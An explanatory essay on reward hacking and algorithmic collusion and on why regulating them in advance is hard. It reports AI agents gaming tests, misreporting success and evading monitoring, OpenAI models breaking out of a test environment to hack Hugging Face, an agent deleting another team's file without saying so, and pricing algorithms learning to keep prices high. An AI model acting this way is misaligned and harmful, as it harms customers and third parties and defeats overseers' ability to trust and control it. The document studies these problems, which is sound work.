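# Why unpredictable strategies discovered by optimising algorithms are hard to regulate in advance

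## How an optimiser finds strategies nobody wrote, and what regulating in advance means

An optimiser is a program that searches for whatever behaviour scores best on a stated goal. Companies use optimisers to set prices, trade securities and, increasingly, carry out whole software tasks. Sometimes an optimiser reaches its goal in a way that its makers neither intended nor foresaw. This happened in July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI was testing several of its models on a hacking benchmark, in an isolated environment and with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused"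 on finding a solution to the test.

Computer intrusion was already a crime, so no gap in the law explains the episode. The problem arose earlier, when OpenAI used a score to measure skill and the models found a way to score well without using that skill. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation normally assumes a firm can predict the risks of its activity, control them, and explain any failure afterwards. All three assumptions are less reliable when the firm uses an optimiser. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem most closely in pricing and trading programs, where regulation is harder still because the harmful strategy may be one that no existing offence clearly covers.

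### Objectives, strategies and search

An optimiser's objective is the quantity its makers tell it to maximise, such as profit for a pricing program or the score for a model on a benchmark. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a plan that specifies what the program does in each situation it can recognise. People can write a simple strategy themselves, such as a thermostat's rule to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above that. With an optimiser, programmers write the objective and the search procedure, and the search produces the strategy.

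Reinforcement learning is one such procedure: learning by trial and error from rewards. Its simple form, Q-learning, is the method in many of the experiments on pricing algorithms. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action, a running estimate of what that action pays in that situation, later profits included. Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest number. Occasionally it tries another at random. Either way it then corrects the number for the action it took:

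new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit. Both are between 0 and 1. When learning stops, the strategy is to take the highest-scoring action in each situation.

The programmer's intention enters that loop only through the profit figure, so if an unwelcome strategy earns slightly more than a welcome one, the procedure will tend to settle on the unwelcome one. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for behaviour that scores highly on the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls some early examples that researchers at DeepMind collected. A simulated boat circled to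 pick up power-ups and never finished its race. A digital claw hovered in front of a ball so that the human judge thought it had grabbed the ball. In both cases the designers had rewarded something that usually accompanies success, and the search found a way to earn the reward without succeeding.

This can happen without reinforcement learning. Rogero also cites a study in which researchers trained a model on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia. The model learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, which worked well until the model was given unfamiliar scans.

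The language-model agents of 2026 add a complication because the search for strategies happens both in training and in use. Training strengthens whatever scored well over many attempts. Once the agent is in use, someone gives it a goal in words and it looks for a way to reach it. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. During a test, the July models pursued a goal set by humans by breaking into Hugging Face, a solution they found themselves.

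### How often AI agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes current cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test case, an agent assigned to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

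The margins of error are wide, so the order of the models near the top means little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, for example, but its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The much larger gap between 1% and 60% suggests that developers can greatly reduce specification gaming, at least on tasks of this kind, and that it is not a fixed property of optimisers.

It is much less clear how far those rates apply in other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on some 20,000 agents built from six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if that cheat had been accepted. An agent's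 rate of cheating therefore depends on how its objective is worded and on whether it has seen teammates cheat. Greater capability does not change the rate in a consistent direction. Rogero found that stronger models cheat more on some benchmarks, with exceptions for particular model families, and less on one.

The figures are lower outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe misreport of success, and around 2% contained a severe evasion of monitoring.

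Explicitly forbidding cheating can reduce it without eliminating it, and sometimes increases it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this at the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking tasks, under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Rogero cites a 2025 result from the evaluator METR, in which cheating on one task rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% after METR added a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

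### The number of strategies open to a simple seller

A listed ban can miss its target because the list is short and the space of strategies is not. A very small example gives the scale. Suppose a seller can charge any of 15 prices, has one rival with the same 15 prices, and remembers only the last pair, its own price and the rival's. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations. A strategy must name one of 15 prices for each of them, so the number of possible strategies is 15 multiplied by itself 225 times:

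15²²⁵ ≈ 10²⁶⁴

A computer that had checked a billion billion strategies every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. If the seller remembers two rounds instead of one, the number of possible strategies has almost 60,000 digits. Real pricing programs may also react to stock, season, the customer and several rivals.

The learning program does not check every possible strategy either. A Q-learning seller of this kind adjusts a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. The strategy it ends with depends on which random trials came early and on what the rival, perhaps also a learner, was doing at the time, so two runs of the same code can produce different strategies.

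The size of that number can mislead, because most of those strategies make no sense, many differ only in situations that would never come up, and a lawmaker doesn't have to review them one by one. A one-sentence cap forbidding the three highest prices would rule out all but about one strategy in 10²². But more than 10²⁴² would remain, with harmful and harmless ones still mixed together, because the harm often lies in a pattern of responses rather than in any particular price. A high price may reflect high costs, or it may be part of an arrangement in which each seller punishes the other for undercutting. A large part of the argument over rules and standards is about whether anyone can describe the harmful patterns in advance.

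### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call these strategies unpredictable can mean that the designer did not foresee them, that nobody could have foreseen them, or that nobody can explain them even afterwards. In practice these do not always occur together, and they call for different remedies.

A designer's failure of foresight is the mildest case. The boat race probably belongs here, since a colleague trying to exploit the scoring rules might have found the loophole in an afternoon. The remedy is more care, which the law can already demand. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine already depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions somebody took against them. But *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that most known cases of reward hacking came to light only after the event. Loopholes look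 obvious once found, so it is hard to judge which of them a careful person would have caught.

A strategy is unforeseeable by anyone when only running the optimiser would have revealed it. Whether a strategy meets that definition depends largely on how specific the prediction has to be. Presumably nobody could have predicted which company OpenAI's models would break into, or in which week. But Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers had warned for decades that powerful systems would seek capabilities such as internet access and exploit flaws in their surroundings. Predicting the general kind of event is enough for some regulatory purposes, such as requiring isolation or an emergency contact.

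A person can be sure that an optimiser will do well on its objective without knowing how it will do so. For example, the chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human. Its human opponent can be almost certain of losing but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does.

That kind of prediction can rest on an unstated condition, as a later experiment showed. The research group Palisade set language models to play Stockfish and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, won no games by normal play, as anyone would have guessed, but hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, in one instance by editing the file that stored the board. "Stockfish will win" was a safe prediction only if both sides kept to chess. A regulator of pricing programs is in a similar position.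 The regulator can easily predict that a good profit-maximiser will raise profit, but cannot infer from this the part that matters, which is whether the program will do so by forecasting demand better or by holding prices up in step with its rivals.

Some strategies remain obscure even with the full record in hand. The small seller's strategy is easier to examine because it is a table of 225 entries that anybody can print, and an economist can enter a price cut and see the response. Large language models have no such table. Reed and colleagues argue that reliable information about how and why an agentic system reached a decision is not available, and that the written reasoning a model produces on request can be plausible without being true. Questioning the model does not settle the matter either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government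 body, found that every model it tried attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, and that the models often failed to admit it when questioned. This kind of unpredictability causes the most difficulty after the harm, when a court wants to know who is to blame. It matters less to someone who only wants to stop the harm from happening again.

### Rules, standards, and acting before or after harm

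In law, a rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 50 kilometres an hour on a certain street. A standard states a general duty, such as driving with due care, and a court decides later what that duty required in a particular case, for example on an icy morning beside a school.

Regulating in advance, or ex ante, means setting requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as tests, licences and design rules. The driving test is an everyday example, and Reed and colleagues point out that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is in effect a driving test for self-driving vehicles. Ex post regulation imposes penalties and liability after harm occurs, such as making a careless driver pay for damage to another car.

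The two distinctions are independent. An examiner who must decide whether a candidate is "safe to drive" applies a standard before any harm occurs, while a fixed schedule of compensation for each type of injury is a rule that applies afterwards. This matters for optimisers because whoever writes a rule must foresee and describe the forbidden conduct before it happens, even if the rule applies only after harm.

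Some rules need less foresight than others. An outcome-based rule sets a result that people must achieve or avoid, but not the method. For example, a limit on exhaust emissions leaves the design of the engine to the manufacturer.

An audit is an examination of an algorithm, its data or its behaviour against a stated criterion. In a car's annual roadworthiness inspection, which is also an audit, the inspector looks at parts such as the tyres and tests the brakes on rollers. Dynamic testing is the equivalent of the brake test, in which the auditor runs the program on chosen inputs and records what it does. Post-market monitoring is a duty to keep collecting and reviewing evidence once a system is in use, much as car makers track defect reports and recall a model when enough of them indicate the same fault.

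Price collusion is one of two harms that recur in research on pricing and trading algorithms. Competing sellers collude when they keep their prices above the level competition would produce, and economists call such prices supracompetitive. Collusion by agreement is illegal in most countries, but tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up without agreeing or communicating, mostly escapes competition law.

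Market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, for instance by entering large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Many of the offences require scienter, meaning intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when a program found the scheme on its own.

There are four competing views on what regulators should do: rely on existing law, enforced after the fact; examine and restrict algorithms before use; write rules about outcomes; or monitor systems in use and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. The choice depends on whether a rule can describe a harmful strategy before anyone has seen it, whether a test before use can predict behaviour in use, whether anyone can measure the harm and trace it to an algorithm, and whether anyone can catch and undo the harm in time.

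## Experiments in which pricing and trading algorithms learned harmful strategies

The small seller with 15 prices and a memory of one round comes from an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two such sellers, which learned by Q-learning, in a simulated market. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no initial information about the market, and they could communicate only through their prices. Both learned to charge well above the competitive price. Much of the later research on pricing algorithms repeats or modifies this experiment, or disputes what it means.

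### Two sellers in a simulated market

In each period both sellers set a price at the same moment. A unit costs 1 to make. The two products are similar but not identical, so the dearer seller loses some of its customers and keeps others, and customers can also buy nothing. If the two prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of all potential customers is

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

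and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × share₁.

The experiment has two benchmark prices. If each seller maximises its profit in a single period, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, which serves here as the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critical re-examination of the experiment, gives the profits per seller per period as 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. By the formula above, about 6% of customers buy nothing at the competitive price and 27% at the monopoly price. The sellers could choose from 15 equally spaced prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

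At first the sellers chose prices at random. The probability of a random choice in period t was e^(−βt), so the sellers experimented less over time, and the decline was faster when β was larger. Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 values of β and 100 values of the learning rate, α, running 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as finished once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, and nearly all sessions met this condition.

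Their measure of success was the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. Its average ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85%, which means each seller earned about 44% more profit than it would have under competition.

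The sellers reached those profits in different ways. Both settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions in that setting. They settled on two different prices in another 37%, and cycled between prices in the rest.

The programs mostly did not set high prices where collusion was impossible, which suggests that their high prices elsewhere were not simply a result of learning badly. Sellers without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut, and they earned little more than the coarse price steps alone would explain. Sellers also came close to competing when the researchers lowered δ, the weight they put on future profit, from 0.95 to 0.35. The profit gain fell to 16%, and the price steps could account for most of that.

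Other changes weakened collusion without ending it. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was 76% when one seller had half the costs of the other, and 70% when each seller could choose among 100 prices. Random entry and exit by one seller weakened collusion most, pushing the gain below 60% and making retaliation so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

### The forced price cut

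Economists call high prices collusive only when each seller keeps its price up because the others would punish a cut. Den Boer's figures for the same market show how this can work. While both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.338 a period. A seller that drops to the competitive price while its rival keeps charging the monopoly price earns 0.368 in that period, a gain of 0.030. But if the rival then matches the lower price for a single period, the seller earns 0.223 instead of 0.338, a loss of 0.115, which is more than three times the gain from the cut.

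A Q-learning seller can learn this without any concept of a rival. If price cuts keep leading to situations with low profits, the value its table assigns to cutting prices falls, and the seller stops cutting them.

To test whether their sellers had learned something of this kind, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then made one seller undercut its rival for one period, at the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. Both sellers then went back to their learned strategies.

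The rival responded by cutting its own price. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that had undercut ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases and lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period before prices recovered. The researchers take this as a sign of punishment, since a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

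The researchers also used the sellers' tables to follow each of the 225 situations forward. In 92% of sessions, all of them led back to the usual high prices, regardless of how the two sellers had come to leave those prices. However, the researchers could not describe the typical strategy. The severity of the response varied from session to session and from one price to the next, with no obvious pattern, and averaging the strategies hid the punishment.

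### Doubts about whether this was collusion

Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly. That leaves four possible combinations of previous prices and 16 strategies for each seller, so they could check all 256 pairs of strategies. They found three pairs in which neither seller would want to switch strategy. In the first, both always charge the low price. In the second, known as grim trigger, both charge the high price until one of them charges the low price, after which both charge the low price for good. In the third, known as win-stay, lose-shift, each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. The last two punish a price cut, so they could count as collusive.

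In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2% in grim trigger, and about 4% with both sellers always charging the low price. The other 53% or so ended in pairs of strategies that were not stable in this sense, even if some of them had high prices. The critics conclude that Q-learning sellers do not "systematically" learn to collude. That word does seem too strong, at least for the two-price market, but a competition authority would still worry about a program that arrives at a collusive arrangement in more than four runs out of ten without being instructed to.

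They also object to using the forced price cut as a test for collusion, showing that non-collusive strategies can produce the same sequence of cut, response and recovery. They report a related criticism by the economists Abada and Lambin, who doubt that a one-period cut reveals a punishment scheme and suggest that insufficient exploration helps explain the high prices. On this account, a seller that stops experimenting too soon never learns that a lower price would have been more profitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough did not collude.

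The original paper gives a partial answer by comparing each seller's learned strategy with the best possible reply to the other's. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were already playing a best reply to the prices they actually met, and the average shortfall was 0.2% of profit. A seller that had overlooked a lucrative price cut should have fallen further short. Within the range tested, the profit gain also tended to be largest when the sellers experimented more. The paper also tested forced price cuts that lasted five periods, and the sellers responded in a similar way.

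These results don't show what would happen if the sellers never stopped experimenting, because in the original design experimentation always dies out. They also don't show that a firm would want to use such a seller. Den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with a simple alternative and found that Q-learning could do very badly. A strategy that is the best reply to another Q-learning seller may work poorly against other kinds of seller.

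Researchers also disagree about how prices depend on what the sellers learn from each period. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when sellers also took into account what their other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the difference lies in how the programs explore, and that sellers do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random and update only their estimate for the price they charged. Both results can hold, and if they do, a modest change in the learning procedure can determine whether prices end up high.

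### How long learning takes

At the midpoint of the original settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average. If a seller changed its price once an hour, as German petrol sellers do on average, that would be about 97 years.

Part of the delay comes from the method, which corrects one entry in the table at a time. Den Boer and colleagues identify a deeper cause, which is that a seller's threat deters nobody while that seller still picks most of its prices at random. Collusive strategies therefore cannot be profitable until experimentation has largely died down. In their two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift could not take hold before period 12,308. When they made experimentation fade ten times faster, the share of runs that ended in collusion fell to 16%, and when they made it fade a hundred times faster, to 1%.

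Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and suggested ways around it. Profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and firms could also train their sellers in a simulation first. When the researchers tested this second idea by pairing trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what each seller had learned applied only to its old partner. But the profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

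*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier experiments, found that sellers using a neural network instead of a table seemed to learn collusion sooner but earn less from it. When a neural-network seller competed against an ordinary Q-learning seller, it exploited its rival and did not collude.

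The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* still argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. It adds that the experiment needs competitors to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. This is a strong objection to the claim that Q-learning would learn to collude in real shops, but it is much weaker against algorithms trained before they start selling.

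### Trading programs that learned to manipulate

In financial markets a program can trade many times a second, and Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could fit into days or even hours. They warn that their results do not apply directly to these markets, because traders usually have less power over prices than shops do. The experiments on trading programs concern a different harm, market manipulation, which one program can commit on its own.

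Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, describe a simulated trader rewarded only for profit. It traded in a market whose prices were used to calculate a benchmark, a published reference price that determines what other contracts pay, and it held contracts tied to that benchmark. The trader learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark, because it gained more on the contracts than it lost on the trades.

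Suppose a trader holds contracts that gain $10,000 for every cent a benchmark rises, and loses $12,000 on trades that push the benchmark up by three cents. The contracts gain $30,000, so the trader finishes $18,000 ahead. A supervisor who looked only at the trader's account in the market where it made those trades would see a $12,000 loss.

A genetic algorithm, which searches in a different way, also arrived at manipulation as its best investment strategy in another simulated market, although its builder had not intended any manipulation. Genetic algorithms try many candidate strategies, keep those that score best, alter and recombine them, and repeat the process.

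Both results show that optimising for profit is enough for an algorithm to learn manipulation in a market where manipulation is profitable. They are weaker evidence about how often it would be profitable in real markets, because a simulated market has no surveillance department or suspicious human traders unless its designers include them.

### Language models as sellers

A language model does not need long training in the market, so the most persuasive objection to the Q-learning experiments does not apply to it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions, in plain English, were to maximise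 long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the seller should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were substantially higher under the one that stressed profitability. There they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When the researchers asked sellers with the profitability instructions whether undercutting usually sells more, the sellers consistently said yes, so the reminder gave the model no new information. Prices changed because of a difference in emphasis that a shopkeeper might introduce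 without thinking.

The researchers also tested one possible cause by rewinding each run to early periods and replacing a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The prices that followed were substantially higher than before. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

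The sellers in those experiments mostly ran on the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixed groups of four sellers competing for 200 periods. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from one of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash), set to its lowest reasoning level. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Sellers have a large incentive to undercut, since one that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

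| Sellers in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
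| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' average price was far above the monopoly price, even though their negative figure looks like a sign of fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, the average price drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so many customers stopped buying that the sellers lost money by it too. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers similarly kept their price at 3.00, where every Gemini seller opened, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers in these runs were worse off than they would have been under a competent cartel, and an authority that used only profits to look for collusion would have missed it.

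Mixing models did not reliably protect customers either, since on average the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. The pairings with Gemini were more collusive than the average of their two uniform markets. Lee attributes this to Gemini's high opening price, which left prices high when the sellers stopped adjusting them. The evidence for the individual effects is weak, because none of the seven is significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. The best-supported effect is the lower profit gain in the market with one seller of each kind, which is significant in a second test after correction.

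These sellers also kept prices high with little punishment, unlike the Q-learning algorithms in the forced price cut test. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18% of the time. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this against Gemini, charging 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85 and earning clearly more. An investigator looking for the firm that had led prices up would therefore find the one that had gained less from the high prices.

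Prices were sometimes higher in markets with more competitors. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), markets with a single type of seller reached a price of 0.26 with three sellers and 0.36, the permitted maximum, with four. When three-seller markets mixed this type with another, the price fell to between 0.112 and 0.118, close to the competitive level.

### From simulated markets to real ones

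A few clean simulations are enough to show that sellers can arrive at high prices with no agreement, communication or human plan, and these experiments do show it. Unlike in a real market, researchers know exactly what the competitive price is, what instructions each program received, and what it would have done if its rival had behaved differently.

The percentages above are shares of simulated runs under settings that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. Firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread among them. Some firms are beginning to use language models. Fish and colleagues mention pricing tools built on generative AI at Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. These models change every few months,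 and Lee expects the ranking of the four to go out of date.

Most of these experiments simplify timing by having all sellers set prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein found that Q-learning sellers could also learn to collude when they took turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning sellers update at random moments and varied how often those moments coincided. Sellers that could see the rival's current price colluded even if the two updated independently. If each knew only the rival's average price since its own last update, they colluded only when they usually updated at the same time.

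Regulation can therefore make a real market more or less like the laboratory conditions. Since 2001 Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues note that most academic studies of the scheme point to higher prices and tacit collusion, and argue that their results are a further reason to avoid combining visible prices with simultaneous changes.

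Other differences between the simulations and real markets remain largely untested, especially in combination. Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of sellers one at a time, and never gave a single firm a lasting cost change that its rival could not see. Such changes are common in real markets. A rival that sees a lower price must then work out whether the firm has found a cheaper supplier or is trying to take its customers, and nobody yet knows how well the learned arrangements would persist under that uncertainty.

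## The view that existing law, enforced after the fact, is enough

Prosecutors have used the same law against cartels that fixed prices in hotel suites and cartels that fixed them by text message. Daniel Glad leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech to competition lawyers in May 2026, he said that "software cannot launder collusion" and argued that pricing software needs no new rule either.

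This approach has an advantage when nobody can list the harmful strategies in advance. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade, however the parties reach them, so it covers methods that nobody had thought of when it was passed. A list of forbidden software features would probably need rewriting every few years.

On this view, a firm is also responsible for the tools it chooses. Glad argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, whoever wrote the code, and that a company that says "the model did it" will face further questions. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise interprets recent statements from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to mean that businesses can't escape liability by delegating decisions to automated systems.

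Free-market critics of new pricing laws also object to their cost. Gardner and Londoño (2026), in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, call further legislation redundant. They point out that pricing software makes it easier to enter a market, because it gives small firms a skill that only large ones could previously afford. Controls before use would apply to all of these firms. Suppose 10,000 shops use pricing programs, 20 of the programs keep prices too high, and a test before use costs £5,000. Testing every program would cost £50 million, or £2.5 million for each harmful one, even if the test catches all 20. The argument is weaker if harmful programs are more common, and nobody knows how common they are.

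Glad is also optimistic about detection. Automated bids, changes to settings and queries to a language model all leave records. More people, including engineers, data scientists and account managers, see an algorithmic scheme than an old-fashioned one, and any of them might report it. In January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions. Whistleblowing works best when there is a scheme to report. If a program learned by itself to keep prices up, its engineers may have noticed only that the results were good.

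### Cases about shared software and shared data

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software used private information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. RealPage also hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

Under the settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects more finely than by state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing.

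State governments have gone further. The landlord Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Reaches $7 Million Settlement* (2025). Koenig (2026) reported in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* that in July 2026 a federal court let four states and the District of Columbia seek civil fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. By November the Justice Department had also proposed a settlement with another large landlord, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

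Two hotel cases show how US courts distinguish legal from potentially illegal use of shared pricing software. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels that used pricing software from a company called Cendyn. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that using the same software is not illegal without evidence that it shares confidential information among competitors. In July 2026 a different appeals court revived a suit against hotels in Atlantic City. Morrison Foerster reports that the plaintiffs in that case alleged that the hotels gave a common platform current private data, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. Glad later stressed that this was a private civil case at an early stage. Criminal law is even less settled. The law firm A&O Shearman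 says that no court has tested how it applies to pricing algorithms, and that a 2015 prosecution involving them ended in a plea deal.

Britain's case also concerns hotels. On 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar. The CMA is concerned that such sharing makes it easier for each chain to predict what the others will do. By June it had not decided whether it had enough evidence to bring formal charges.

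California's *AB 325*, in force since January 2026, stays close to existing law. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. SCOCAblog reports that the term covers any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or influence prices. The law also bans coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. Its main practical change may be procedural, since plaintiffs need only allege a plausible conspiracy, not facts that tend to rule out independent action.

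In all these cases, competitors are suspected of using a common intermediary, a tactic that competition lawyers call hub-and-spoke and knew long before machine learning. The cases are good evidence that existing law can deal with a known tactic when firms use new software to carry it out, but little evidence about sellers like those of Calvano and colleagues, which learned to collude without an intermediary. California's legislators knew about this limit. Their analysis of AB 325, which Paul, Weiss quote, says that businesses with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". SCOCAblog regrets that the legislators dropped an earlier draft, which would have banned any pricing algorithm that several firms in a market used. But even that draft would not have covered two firms that each built their own algorithm.

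### Regulators that rejected autonomy as a defence

A firm might instead argue that the algorithm, not a person, made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and how the debt recovery that followed did serious and lasting damage. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. A parliamentary report supported the regulator.

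Reed and colleagues give two more examples of regulators taking this position. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece held the company Clearview AI responsible when its software collected and indexed more than three billion images of faces. In March 2023 Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT, which included personal data in its answers without a legal basis.

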